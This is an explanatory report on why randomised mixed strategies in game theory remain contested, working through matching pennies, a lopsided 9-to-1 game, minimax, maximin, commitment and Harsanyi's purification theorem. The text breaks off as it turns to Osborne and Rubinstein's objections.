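# Why randomised mixed strategies remain contested as a model of human decision-making in games

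## What is a mixed strategy, and why does game theory use one?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others choose. A mixed strategy is a plan to choose among several actions at random, with fixed probabilities. For example, a card player who bluffs at random on one weak hand in three follows a mixed strategy. Many games, including some very simple ones, have no stable solution unless players can randomise, so people use mixed strategies wherever they apply game theory, from economics to evolutionary biology. Mixed strategies remain contested as a model of human decisions because critics object that a player in such a solution gains nothing by keeping to the required probabilities, and that people seldom seem to choose this way.

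In game theory, a game has players, a set of strategies for each player, and payoffs, which are numbers representing how much each player values each outcome. A pure strategy is a plan that fixes one definite action for every situation the player may face. In a game where each player moves once without seeing the other's move, a pure strategy is a single action. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's pure strategies, and a pure strategy is the special case in which one plan has probability 1.

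Random choice turns the result of a game into a lottery, so the theory needs a way to compare lotteries. The standard assumption is that players rank them by expected payoff, which is the sum of each outcome's payoff multiplied by its probability. Payoffs need not equal sums of money, and they also reflect a person's attitude to risk. Osborne (2004), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, describes a person who prefers outcome *a* to *b*, and *b* to *c*. If the payoffs are 10, 9 and 0, this person would rather have *b* for certain than any gamble between *a* and *c* in which the chance of *a* is below 9/10. If they are 10, 1 and 0, the person prefers the gamble whenever the chance of *a* is above 1/10.

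Game theory assumes that people rank gambles by their expected payoff, but real preferences do not always fit this assumption. Many people say they would prefer a certain $2 million to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $10 million, an 89 per cent chance of $2 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $10 million to an 11 per cent chance of $2 million. No payoff function allows both preferences, because removing an 89 per cent chance of $2 million from each option in the first pair gives the second pair. Osborne keeps the assumption anyway, as most game theorists do. It also makes experiments harder to interpret, because an experimenter controls the prizes, but the payoffs, as Nachbar points out in *Game Theory Basics I* (2023), are in the subjects' heads. A laboratory result that looks like a failure of the theory may come from altruism,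 spite or a dislike of risk.

Game theorists usually solve a game by looking for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one per player, where no player gains by changing only their own.

### Matching pennies

Two players each lay down a coin, heads or tails up. If the coins match, player 1 wins a dollar from player 2, and if they differ, player 2 wins a dollar from player 1. Whichever sides they choose, the loser would have won by choosing the other side, so the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies.

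If player 2 shows heads with probability q, player 1 expects q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 dollars from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. If q is above 1/2, player 1 should show heads every time, and player 2 would then want to switch to tails every time. If q is below 1/2, player 1 should show tails every time, and player 2 would then want to switch to heads every time. Heads and tails pay player 1 the same (nothing, on average) only when q = 1/2, and then any mixture of the two is equally good, including half and half. The same calculation applies to player 2, so the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players show heads with probability 1/2.

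A mixed equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which at least one player uses a mixed strategy that is not pure. Osborne describes it as a steady state in which individual choices vary from one play to the next, but the pattern of choices stays the same and nobody has a reason to depart from it.

### The 9-to-1 game

The oddest feature of mixed equilibrium is hard to see in matching pennies because the game is so symmetrical. A lopsided version shows it more clearly, and the rest of this report uses that version as its running example. Row chooses Up or Down, Column chooses Left or Right, and neither sees the other's choice. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

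| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 9, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Down | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Again, no pair of pure strategies is stable. If the players start at Up and Left, Column wants to switch to Right. Row then wants Down, Column then wants Left, and Row then wants Up, which returns them to Up and Left.

In the mixed equilibrium, Row plays Up with some probability p. Column gets 1 from Left when Row plays Down, so Left has an expected payoff of 1 − p. Column gets 1 from Right when Row plays Up, so Right has an expected payoff of p. Column is willing to mix only if these payoffs are equal, which requires p = 1/2.

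Now suppose that Column plays Left with probability q. Row's expected payoff is 9q from Up and 1 − q from Down. Row is willing to mix only if 9q = 1 − q, which gives q = 1/10.

In equilibrium, Row plays Up half the time and Column plays Left one time in ten. Row's expected payoff is 9 × 1/10 = 0.9 and Column's is 0.5. The outcome that gives Row a payoff of 9 occurs only one time in twenty.

Each player's probabilities come from the other player's payoffs. If Row's prize at Up and Left falls from 9 to 1, the equation for Column's mixture becomes q = 1 − q, so Column plays Left half the time. If the prize rises to 99, Column plays Left one time in a hundred. Row still plays Up half the time in both cases, though most people new to the game would expect a bigger prize on Up to make Row play it more often. Nachbar warns students that a common mistake in such problems is to do the algebra correctly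 and then give each player the other's probabilities.

### Why every action in the mix is a best reply

Both solutions relied on the indifference condition. In a mixed equilibrium, every action a player uses with positive probability gives that player the same expected payoff. When the other players' strategies are fixed, the expected payoff of a mixed strategy is the average of its actions' expected payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. If one action in the mix had a lower expected payoff than the best available action, moving its probability to the best action would raise the average, so the original mixture would not be a best reply. Every action in an equilibrium mix must therefore be a best reply. Conversely, any mixture of best replies is itself a best reply, because it also earns the highest available expected payoff.

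In rock-paper-scissors, let a win be worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Nachbar calculates the expected payoffs against an opponent who plays rock with probability 1/6, paper with 1/3 and scissors with 1/2. They are 1/6 for rock, −1/3 for paper and 1/6 for scissors. Rock, scissors and every mixture of the two are therefore best replies, but any mixture that includes paper is worse. This opponent is not playing an equilibrium strategy. In the game's only equilibrium, both players choose each action with probability 1/3, and all three actions then have the same expected payoff.

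A mixed equilibrium is never strict. In a strict equilibrium, every player would do worse by changing strategy, but a player who mixes could switch to any single action in the mix without lowering their expected payoff. The best-known objection to mixed strategies starts from this fact.

### From Borel to Nash

Mixed strategies are older than game theory. Fillion, in *The surprisingly old origins of modern decision and game theory*, traces the first mixed solution of a game to a 1713 book on games of chance by Pierre Rémond de Montmort. The solution was for a card game called Le Her, and the book credits it to a colleague named Waldegrave.

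General work on mixed strategies began with the French mathematician Émile Borel. According to Kjeldsen (2001), in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, Borel introduced them in a 1921 note on symmetric two-player games, and asked whether a player could always find a mixture that gives an even chance of winning whatever the opponent does. He showed that such a mixture exists for games with three pure strategies, and by 1923 he had shown the same for five. He thought the result would probably hold for seven, but doubted that it held for larger numbers.

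John von Neumann settled the matter in 1928 for all two-player zero-sum games with finitely many pure strategies. In a zero-sum game one player's gain is always the other's loss. His reasoning is easiest to follow in matching pennies. Suppose that player 2 somehow learns player 1's strategy before choosing. If player 1 has a pure strategy, player 1 loses a dollar. If player 2's pure strategy leaks out instead, player 2 loses a dollar. So the most that player 1 can guarantee is −1, the least to which player 2 can hold player 1 is +1, and between these two numbers pure strategies settle nothing. Von Neumann's remedy was to let each player choose probabilities and then draw the action from an urn. A player who shows heads with probability 1/2 breaks even on average, even against an opponent who knows about the 1/2, so long as the opponent cannot see the draw. Both numbers become 0 and the gap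 closes. Von Neumann proved that it always does. With x and y for the players' mixed strategies and u for player 1's expected payoff,

max over x of (min over y of u(x, y)) = min over y of (max over x of u(x, y)).

This is the minimax theorem, and the number on both sides is the value of the game. A player's maximin strategy is the one that makes their guaranteed expected payoff as high as possible. In a zero-sum game the maximin strategies and the equilibrium strategies are the same, but in other games they can differ. In an example from Nachbar, two players want to make the same choice, A or B. If both choose A, player 1 gets 8 and player 2 gets 10. If both choose B, player 1 gets 10 and player 2 gets 8. If their choices differ, both get nothing. Player 1 chooses A with probability 5/9 in the maximin strategy and 4/9 in the mixed equilibrium.

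In 1944 von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the first coherent book on game theory. It gave a simpler proof of the minimax theorem and the first systematic treatment of expected utility. In 1953 the mathematician Maurice Fréchet proposed that Borel was the real initiator of game theory. Von Neumann granted that Borel had conceived of mixed strategies first, but insisted that without the minimax theorem "there could be no theory of games on these bases".

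The minimax theorem covers only two players with opposed interests. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium if the players can use mixed strategies, whether or not their interests are opposed.

The 9-to-1 game shows why mixing helps. Each player's best replies form a path on a square, with Row's probability of Up (p) along the bottom and Column's probability of Left (q) up the side. When q is below 1/10, Row does best with Down, so Row's path starts at the bottom left corner and climbs the left edge. At q = 1/10 Row is indifferent and every mixture is a best reply, so the path runs straight across to the right edge. Above 1/10 Row does best with Up, and the path climbs to the top right corner. Column's path runs from the top left corner along the top to the middle, straight down,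 and along the bottom to the bottom right corner. Because both paths are unbroken and each joins a different pair of opposite corners, they have to cross. They do so at p = 1/2 and q = 1/10, where each player's mixture is a best reply to the other's. If the players may use only pure strategies, only the corners of the square remain. Row's best replies occupy two corners and Column's occupy the other two, so they never meet.

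Each player's best-response path is unbroken because it includes the stretch where the player is indifferent between strategies. Critics find this indifference the hardest feature of mixed equilibrium to accept, but it also makes an equilibrium exist.

For larger games, Nash replaced the picture with a fixed-point theorem. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) defines a continuous rule that shifts each player's probabilities towards any pure strategy that would do better than the player's present mixture. The rule leaves every player's mixture unchanged only at an equilibrium, and a theorem of L. E. J. Brouwer implies that such a point exists, so every finite game has an equilibrium. An infinite game may have none, even with a single player. If the player can name any probability below 1 and wins a billion dollars with that probability, there is no best choice because a higher number is always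 available.

Nash's second paper also solves a small poker game for three players. Each player antes, receives one high or low card, and bets or passes in turn. The best hands among those that bet share the pot. In the game's only equilibrium, the first player opens on a high card only about 31 per cent of the time, and the third player, if the other two pass, opens on a low card about 64 per cent of the time. Nash derived both the slow play of high cards and the bluffing on low ones from the payoffs, without assuming anything about the players' nerve.

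### Three separate questions

Nash's theorem leaves open what the probabilities in an equilibrium represent, and disputes about mixed strategies often conflate questions that need different answers. One is whether a rational player, who does equally well with any action in the mix, should choose at random. Some people with much at stake have thought so. Nachbar repeats the story of a captain of the American submarine USS Lapon who used dice to randomise the sudden turns that expose a vessel following behind.

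We need experiments and records of play to find out whether people in general choose at random, and in the proportions that the equilibrium requires. This is a separate question from whether they should, since people may fail to do what they should, or may randomise for reasons unrelated to equilibrium.

A mixed equilibrium might describe behaviour correctly even if no individual randomises. Osborne imagines a large population of players for each role in matching pennies. Half of each population always show heads, the other half always show tails, and players are matched at random. Every player then faces an opponent who shows heads with probability 1/2, and nobody gains by changing. Proof that no individual ever randomises would therefore not settle whether a mixed equilibrium describes behaviour correctly.

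## Why should an indifferent player randomise in the right proportions?

Suppose that Row, in the 9-to-1 game, is certain that Column will play Left one time in ten. Up and Down then both have an expected payoff of 0.9. Row's equilibrium strategy is to choose between them by tossing a fair coin. But Row's payoffs give no reason to prefer this to playing Up for certain, playing Down for certain, or rolling a die and playing Up only on a six, since all of these have the same expected payoff.

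Yet the equilibrium fails if Row does not randomise in the right proportions. If Row plays Up with probability 0.6, Column expects 0.6 from Right and 0.4 from Left, and should play Right every time. The right proportions matter only because they keep Column indifferent, but Row has no interest in doing that and would much rather see Column play Left. The indifference objection is that a mixed equilibrium requires each player to choose one particular mixture, but neither player has a reason to prefer that mixture to the others.

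Hendon, Jacobsen and Sloth (1992), in *Fictitious Play and the Interpretation of Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, add two practical complaints. If people in the real situation can randomise, the list of pure strategies should have included random choices from the start, and if they cannot, the game may have no equilibrium at all. Randomising also takes effort, especially when no coin or die produces the required probability. Since every action in the mix is equally good, even a little effort makes a pure choice better. They also think critics have aimed the indifference objection too narrowly, since it applies to any Nash equilibrium in which a player has several best replies. That is correct, but many pure equilibria escape the objection because they are strict, and no mixed equilibrium is strict.

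Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, argues that game theorists misdescribe an equilibrium strategy when they treat it only as a plan of action, because it also includes the considerations that make the plan a good one. On this reading, Row's probability of 1/2 can be part of the reasoning that makes Column's plan sensible, without describing anything Row does. This removes the puzzle about Row's motive, but the equilibrium then no longer implies that Row will toss a coin.

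The philosopher Kevin Zollman instead treats a mixed strategy as actual randomising. In *On the normative status of mixed strategies* (2020), he asks when a rational person should regard randomising as strictly better than every alternative. He argues that the essential feature of a mixed strategy is that the person chooses to be less certain about their own action than they could be. Someone who maximises expected payoff never pays to avoid free information, and likewise should never go out of their way to know less about their own next action. Standard decision theory therefore permits a coin toss between equally good options but never requires one.

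Column cannot punish Row for abandoning the coin, because Column chooses without seeing Row's choice and so cannot respond to a secret change in Row's strategy. Zollman sets out what would have to hold for the threat of punishment to work. Each player must have a belief about the other's strategy and play a best reply to it, and these beliefs must be true whatever the players do. In matching pennies, a player who thinks of showing heads three times in four must then expect the opponent to know it and respond perfectly. The player would lose 75 per cent of the time instead of 50 per cent, and so has a definite reason to stay at one half, but only if the opponent is something like a mind-reader.

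### Concealment in zero-sum games

Von Neumann and Morgenstern defended mixing as a precaution in zero-sum games, where a cautious player prepares for an opponent who has worked out the player's strategy. Von Neumann used matching pennies to show that the right mixture protects against such an opponent as long as the result of the random draw stays secret.

The economists Philip Reny and Arthur Robson turned this idea into a model in *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria*. They suppose that each player privately attaches some probability to the opponent finding out the player's mixed strategy.

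In matching pennies, even a small suspicion that the opponent will find out the probabilities gives a player a reason to randomise evenly. Suppose player 1 shows heads with probability p and thinks there is a chance t that player 2 will find out p. If player 2 does not find out, they show heads half the time and player 1 breaks even whatever p is. If player 2 does find out, they pick the better side and player 1 loses |2p − 1| dollars on average. Player 1's expected loss is therefore t × |2p − 1|, which for any t above zero is smallest only at p = 1/2.

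The same calculation at least partly answers the complaint about effort. Showing heads every time costs player 1 an expected t dollars, so a player who sees a one-in-a-hundred chance of discovery should accept up to a cent's worth of trouble to randomise properly. Randomising isn't worth any trouble to a player who sees no chance of discovery.

Reny and Robson prove that, for nearly all two-player games, their model has equilibria arbitrarily close to any well-behaved equilibrium of the original game, and that in these equilibria almost every type of player strictly prefers their own strategy. They interpret an equilibrium mixture as partly deliberate randomisation and partly the opponent's uncertainty about which randomisation the player will use. The second part is similar to purification, in which private information makes deterministic choices look random to others.

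The defence assumes that the opponent can follow the player's reasoning and discover the odds, but cannot discover the result of the draw. Zollman gives the example of a "tell", a mannerism that reveals whether a poker player is bluffing. Randomising doesn't help a player with a tell, because the opponent can detect which action the draw selected.

He compares this with a puzzle called Death in Damascus. A traveller must go to Aleppo or Damascus, and Death, who predicts people's choices perfectly, will be waiting in the predicted city, so either choice is fatal. If Death can foresee that the traveller will toss a coin but not how it will land, tossing the coin raises the chance of survival from zero to one half.

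Playing safe also makes sense only against an opponent good enough to be a threat. If a rock-paper-scissors opponent chooses scissors half the time and rock only one time in six, the safe mixture of one third each earns nothing on average, while rock earns 1/6 a round. A player who maximises expected payoff has no separate reason to give up that gain for safety. Zollman accepts that the wish to be safe has no force in standard decision theory unless one adds something to the theory. The Reny and Robson model adds the chance that the opponent discovers the player's strategy. A player who is sure of facing an equilibrium opponent who has learned nothing is still indifferent.

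### Safety points to a different mixture in the 9-to-1 game

In the 9-to-1 game, which is not zero-sum, a player who wants safety and a player who wants equilibrium choose different strategies.

If Row plays Up with probability p, Row's expected payoff is 9p when Column plays Left and 1 − p when Column plays Right. The smaller of these payoffs is largest when the two are equal, at p = 1/10. Row's maximin strategy is therefore to play Up with probability 1/10, which gives Row an expected payoff of 0.9 whatever Column does.

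| Row's strategy | Column always plays Left | Column always plays Right | Column plays Left one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin (Up 1/10) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Equilibrium (Up 1/2) | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Row's equilibrium strategy earns 0.9 only if Column mixes in exactly the right proportions. If Column always plays Right, Row gets 0.5. Column's equilibrium strategy carries a similar risk. Playing Left one time in ten earns Column only 0.1 if Row always plays Down, whereas playing Left half the time guarantees 0.5, Column's equilibrium payoff.

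Equilibrium play exposes both players to a risk and gives neither anything in return, because Column's equilibrium mixture is also the one a hostile Column would choose to minimise Row's payoff. That mixture makes Row's better option worth 0.9, and no other mixture makes it worth less. Row therefore gets only what Row could have guaranteed against an enemy.

John Harsanyi called such games "unprofitable" and held, in 1966, that rational players should use their maximin strategies in them. In *Some Thoughts on the Minimax Principle* (1972), Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler discussed one such game and said they did not know what to recommend, though maximin seemed preferable to them. They also gave examples meant to cast doubt on the standard advice for two-player zero-sum games that unfold over several moves. By 1985, Aumann found it "hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium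 strategies" in unprofitable games.

Maximin has a weakness of its own. Suppose Row expects Column to use maximin and so to play Left half the time. Up is then worth 4.5 to Row and Down only 0.5, so Row should abandon maximin and play Up. If Column can foresee that, Column should play Right. The two maximin strategies are therefore not an equilibrium, and a player who is confident that the other will use maximin has a good reason not to use it. Maximin suits a player who has no idea what the other will do.

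A second difficulty appears when the game changes slightly. Ismail (2014), in *Maximin equilibrium*, takes a game equivalent to the one Aumann and Maschler discussed. The equilibrium payoffs are 3 for one player and 4 for the other, and their maximin strategies guarantee the same amounts. He then gives each player a third action, "trick". A player who chooses trick gets 0, and an opponent who does not choose it loses a tiny amount. The old equilibrium survives, since nobody would give up 3 or 4 to get 0. But no mixture of the old actions now guarantees even 0, so the maximin strategy is to play trick. A player who follows the maximin rule mechanically therefore gives up 3 or 4 to guard against a move no sensible opponent would make. Ismail repairs the rule by having players guard only against deviations that would profit the opponent.

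In larger games, equilibrium play can do worse than maximin. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, construct two-player games in which both players do strictly better when both use maximin than they do in any Nash equilibrium. Small changes to the payoffs generally leave this ranking intact, provided that each player has at least two actions and one of them has at least three. The 9-to-1 game is too small to meet this condition, so maximin only ties with equilibrium there. Hargreaves Heap and Seven also describe games in which a population of maximin players would resist invasion by equilibrium players, while maximin players could invade a population that played the equilibrium. This counts against the argument that evolution or competition must eliminate anyone who does not play equilibrium strategies, but it does not show that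 maximin is rational for a player who can work out what the opponent will do.

None of this gives Row a clear rule. Aumann returned to the problem with Jacques Drèze in *When all is said and done, how should you play* (2005), which starts from the view that even a unique equilibrium does not settle how the players should play or what payoff they should expect.

### Players who want their odds known

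Some people do randomise on purpose. Tax authorities audit some returns at random, shops hold unpredictable sales, and poker players bluff. Osborne and Rubinstein, in lecture notes based on their textbook, doubt that mixed equilibrium captures why, because people usually randomise to influence what others do. A tax authority wants taxpayers to know how often it audits, and it is not indifferent between auditing one return in a thousand and one in ten. In a simultaneous game, however, each player takes the other's behaviour as given.

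Their notes include an inspection game that makes this easy to check. A soldier on night guard can stay awake or sleep, and an officer can inspect or not. The soldier gets 2 for staying awake, 3 for sleeping undetected, and −10 if the officer catches him asleep. If the soldier is awake, the officer gets 2 for inspecting and 3 for not inspecting. If the soldier is asleep, the officer gets 1 for inspecting and 0 for not inspecting.

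In the mixed equilibrium the officer inspects one night in 13, which makes sleeping worth 3 × 12/13 − 10 × 1/13 = 2, the same as staying awake. The soldier sleeps half the time, which makes the officer indifferent, with an expected payoff of 1.5. Changing the severity of the punishment would change how often the officer inspects, but not how often the soldier sleeps. To make the soldier sleep less in equilibrium, one has to raise the officer's reward for a catch. If it rises from 1 to 9, the soldier sleeps one night in ten.

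If the officer announces the odds of inspection in advance and sticks to them, a rate slightly above one night in 13 makes it better for the soldier to stay awake every night. The officer's payoff then rises from 1.5 to about 2.9. The officer is no longer indifferent and strictly prefers this rate, because a lower one would lead the soldier to sleep and a higher one would waste effort on inspections. The officer's mixture is almost exactly the equilibrium one, but the soldier's behaviour is quite different from the equilibrium prediction, since he now never sleeps.

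The 9-to-1 game works the same way. If Row can publicly commit to playing Up with probability 0.49, Column gets 0.51 from Left and 0.49 from Right, and so plays Left. Row then expects 9 × 0.49 = 4.41, nearly five times the equilibrium payoff. Row must still hide the result of the draw, because if Column could see Row's action, Column would always choose the reply that left Row with nothing. The concealment defence therefore needs correcting for games that are not zero-sum, where a player must hide the action but may gain a great deal by publishing the odds.

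Commitment gives a good reason to randomise in definite proportions, and it seems to fit auditors better than the simultaneous game does, but it works only if others believe it. Once the soldier has decided to stay awake, an inspection on any given night lowers the officer's payoff by 1 and achieves nothing, so the officer is tempted to skip it. Similarly, once Row has persuaded Column to play Left, Row would like to play Up for certain. To be believed, the player needs a fixed rule, a reputation, or a device that others can check.

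Zollman finds the same need in medical trials. A researcher may assign patients to treatments at random because colleagues would otherwise suspect her of putting the healthier ones in the group she hopes will do well. She would prefer to assign them in a way she thought better if she could still convince her colleagues that the assignment was random.

### Poker and the opponent's uncertainty

Poker is close to a pure zero-sum game, and its players meet repeatedly, which makes it less mysterious how an opponent could come to know a player's strategy. If a player follows one strategy for a whole career, opponents have time to learn it and eventually reply as though they could read the player's mind.

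Players can also adapt, but some adapt faster than others. The professional poker player Annie Duke has described a match against Erik Seidel, who knew her play well and adjusted faster than she did whenever she changed her approach. She stopped trying to outguess him, adopted a strategy designed to limit the most she could lose, and won. One match proves little because luck matters so much in poker, but whatever the result, a player who expects an opponent to learn faster should play in a way that gives the opponent little to learn.

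Repetition answers the indifference objection, because departing from the equilibrium mixture now has consequences in later hands. But it also changes the game, since a strategy is now a plan for a long series of hands, and the player is indifferent only when a single hand is considered alone.

It is still not obvious that a player needs to randomise. Zollman reports that several poker authors instead recommend playing in a way that opponents cannot learn. A player can let the decision to bluff depend on the opponent's stack of chips, the time spent at the table, and other details that the opponent is unlikely to connect with it. This is a pure strategy, and the opponent may never work it out. The decision can also depend on the cards in the player's hand. Even this may be unnecessary against an opponent who is not trying to learn. Osborne and Rubinstein similarly remark that a child playing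 a version of matching pennies with fingers is trying to guess or mislead the other child, and is probably not choosing at random.

In Zollman's view, the player wants the opponent to be uncertain. The player's own uncertainty is a side effect, worth accepting only when there is no other way to keep the opponent uncertain. The traveller in Death in Damascus would be just as happy to go to Aleppo for certain if Death could not predict it.

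Zollman concludes that good reasons for mixing are scarce. Some non-standard theories of choice allow a person to strictly prefer a mixture, but he thinks they all share one problem. Anyone who prefers the mixture to one of its actions will be disappointed when the coin selects that action, and will want to toss again. The officer has this problem when the die calls for an inspection on a night when the soldier is certain to be awake. A player in matching pennies avoids it as long as the opponent cannot see how the coin landed, because heads and tails are still equally good after the toss.

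He does allow for a few cases. A forgetful driver who cannot tell two identical turnings apart may do better by turning at random than by any fixed rule. Another case is a rule for a large group, such as the people deciding separately whether to go to the El Farol bar in Santa Fe, which is pleasant when it is not too crowded. If they all follow the same rule, the only equilibrium is a mixed one, where each person goes with a certain probability. Anyone who wants a rule that is fair and simple enough to announce has a reason to choose it, but the people asked to follow it are still indifferent between going and staying at home.

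## Can small private payoff differences make deterministic play look random?

The reasons for mixing that Zollman accepts all involve a player who deliberately leaves the choice to chance. In 1973 John Harsanyi proposed that a mixed equilibrium needs no such player, because nobody knows another person's payoffs exactly. On a given day Row may have a slight liking for Up, perhaps because it is the nearer button, and Column cannot know this. Row picks whichever action is better once that liking is counted. Column knows only how common such likings are, and so is as uncertain about Row's action as if Row had tossed a coin.

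Game theorists call this account purification because it replaces each mixed strategy with a pure strategy that depends on private information. It directly addresses the indifference objection, since nearly every player in Harsanyi's version would do worse by acting differently.

### The 9-to-1 game with private bonuses

Suppose Row gets a bonus of εa for playing Up and Column gets a bonus of εb for playing Left, where ε is a small number, say 0.1, that both players know. The values of a and b are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Before choosing, Row sees only a and Column sees only b.

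| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 9 + εa, εb | εa, 1 |
| Down | 0, 1 + εb | 1, 0 |

A pure strategy for Row is now a rule that assigns one action to each value of a. Let p be the probability that Row plays Up, averaged over the possible values of a, and let q be the overall probability that Column plays Left.

Row expects 9q + εa from Up and 1 − q from Down, so its best rule is to play Up if a is above the cutoff (1 − 10q)/ε and Down if it is below. Column expects 1 − p + εb from Left and p from Right, so its best rule is to play Left if b is above the cutoff (2p − 1)/ε and Right if it is below.

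The chance that a number drawn evenly from 0 to 1 lies above a cutoff is 1 minus the cutoff. This gives two equations:

p = 1 − (1 − 10q)/ε

q = 1 − (2p − 1)/ε

Substituting one into the other gives

p = (10 + 9ε + ε²)/(20 + ε²),

and q then follows from the second equation.

| ε | Row plays Up if a is above | P(Up) | Column plays Left if b is above | P(Left) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.272 | 0.728 | 0.914 | 0.086 |
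| 0.1 | 0.455 | 0.545 | 0.905 | 0.095 |
| 0.01 | 0.495 | 0.505 | 0.9005 | 0.0995 |
| Limit as ε shrinks to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

As ε shrinks, the probabilities approach the mixed equilibrium of the original game, 1/2 and 1/10, even though neither player randomises. When ε is 0.1, a Row with a = 0.8 expects about 0.939 from Up and 0.905 from Down, so strictly prefers Up. A Row with a = 0.2 expects 0.879 from Up and strictly prefers Down. Row is indifferent only if a falls exactly on the cutoff, which has probability zero.

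Row plays Up more than half the time because of Column's bonus for Left, not Row's own bonus for Up. A Column player whose b is exactly at the cutoff gets a bonus of about 0.09 for Left, and is indifferent only if Row's probability of playing Up is 0.09 higher than that of playing Down. If only Row had a bonus, Row would still play Up exactly half the time. As in the original game, each player's probabilities depend on the other's payoffs.

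The even spread of a and b simplifies the algebra, but the limit does not depend on it. For any continuous distribution of a and b between 0 and 1, both players' cutoffs must also lie between 0 and 1. Column's cutoff then implies that 2p − 1 lies between 0 and ε, and Row's implies the same for 1 − 10q. As ε shrinks to 0, p approaches 1/2 and q approaches 1/10.

### The theorem and its conditions

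Harsanyi's theorem extends this to almost all finite games, with any number of players. It adds small random disturbances to the payoffs, and each player sees only their own. If the disturbances are independent across players and have continuous distributions, then for any equilibrium of the original game, the disturbed game has a pure-strategy equilibrium with nearly the same frequencies of play. The difference vanishes as the disturbances shrink. In the disturbed game's equilibrium, a player has a single best reply to almost every disturbance they might see. The same disturbances work for all the equilibria of a game.

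If the private payoff differences are not continuously distributed, players may have to randomise again. Suppose that Row's a is either 0 or 1 with equal chances, ε is 0.1, and everything else stays the same. If Row plays Up when a is 1 and Down when it is 0, Up occurs exactly half the time. Every Column then prefers Left, so Row should play Up even when a is 0. Equilibrium therefore requires the Row with a = 0 to play Up about 9 per cent of the time. That Row is indifferent between Up and Down, so it has no more reason to choose 9 per cent than Row had to toss a coin in the original game.

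Independence matters because each player must remain unsure about the other. If a and b were always equal, Column could work out Row's bonus from its own, and so predict the action Row's rule prescribes. The players would know each other's payoffs, and with small bonuses the game, like the original, would have no pure-strategy equilibrium.

A two-by-two game has eight payoffs, so it can be treated as a point in an eight-dimensional space, and larger games as points in spaces with more dimensions. Harsanyi's *Oddness of the Number of Equilibrium Points* gave a new proof that almost all finite games have a finite and odd number of equilibria, where "almost all" means that the exceptions form a closed set of measure zero in the space of payoffs. Payoffs picked at random from a continuous range therefore have zero probability of producing an exception, and a game that is not an exception does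 not become one after a small enough change in its payoffs.

"Almost all" in the purification result means the games in which every equilibrium is regular. An equilibrium is regular if the equations that determine it have a non-zero Jacobian, which is the determinant of their rates of change with respect to the probabilities. When the Jacobian is not zero, a slight change in the equations moves the solution only slightly. The equations for the 9-to-1 game are 1 − 10q = 0 and 2p − 1 = 0, and their Jacobian is 20. With the bonuses it becomes 20 + ε², the denominator in the formula for p.

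*A short proof of Harsanyi's purification theorem* (Govindan, Reny and Robson, 2003) simplified the original argument and weakened its technical assumptions. The proof requires only that, whatever mixed strategies the other players use, there is zero probability that a player's payoff disturbance leaves two actions exactly tied.

The proof begins with a guess about how often each player takes each action. Almost every type has one best reply to the guess, and adding up the types that favour each action gives a new set of frequencies. Because ties have probability zero, these frequencies change without jumps as the guess changes. If the new frequencies match the guess, it is an equilibrium of the disturbed game in which the types play pure strategies. Some guess close to the original equilibrium has this property, because the original equilibrium is regular and small disturbances change the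 original equations only a little.

A plot of the two best-reply paths in the 9-to-1 game shows the last step. Row's path had a level stretch at q = 1/10. With ε at 0.1, that stretch rises from 0.09 at the left edge to 0.10 at the right, and each point on it is now the average of many definite choices. Column's vertical stretch at p = 1/2 now runs from 0.50 at the top to 0.55 at the bottom. The tilted stretches still cross, close to the original crossing point.

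### An equilibrium that the theorem misses

The theorem can fail when an equilibrium relies on an exact tie between payoffs. Consider this game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Up is weakly dominated by Down, which is never worse for Row and is sometimes better. If Column plays Left for certain, Row gets 1 from either action and may mix. If Row plays Up at least half the time, Left is a best reply for Column. The game therefore has a range of equilibria in which Column plays Left and Row plays Up with any probability from 1/2 to 1. It also has a strict equilibrium at Down and Right.

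Adding small private bonuses to this game eliminates every equilibrium in which Column plays Left. Row gets a bonus for Up and Column gets one for Left, each as likely to be negative as positive. Down is already at least as good as Up, so Row prefers Up only if the bonus is positive, which happens at most half the time. Left is then no better than Right for Column before the bonus, so Column plays Left at most half the time. But if Column plays Right at least half the time, Down beats Up by at least 0.5, which no small bonus can offset. Row therefore always plays Down, and Column always replies with Right.

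With different bonuses, some of the mixing would have survived. If three in four Rows slightly prefer Up, there is an equilibrium in which Column always plays Left and Row plays Up three-quarters of the time. If nine in ten do, Row plays Up nine-tenths of the time. The bonuses determine how often Row plays Up here, whereas in the 9-to-1 game the payoffs fix the frequencies and the details of the bonuses hardly matter.

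Ties arise naturally in games with several moves, so such games aren't just rare exceptions, even though a slight change to a single payoff breaks the tie. If the first player can end the game at once, the second player's plan doesn't affect the result when that happens, so the payoff table repeats the same numbers. Models of communication have a similar problem, since messages that don't affect payoffs directly matter only through the responses they provoke. *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences* (2024) cites work by Diehl and Kuzmics on equilibria that exist when everyone knows the sender's preferences but vanish when the other players become even slightly uncertain about them.

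### Breakfast and the price of eggs

Even where Harsanyi's theorem holds, it may not describe how people choose. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Lecture 14*, raise three objections to a closely related idea, in which a player's action depends on private information that the player regards as irrelevant. Harsanyi's players care about their bonuses, so the objections need to be tested separately against his version.

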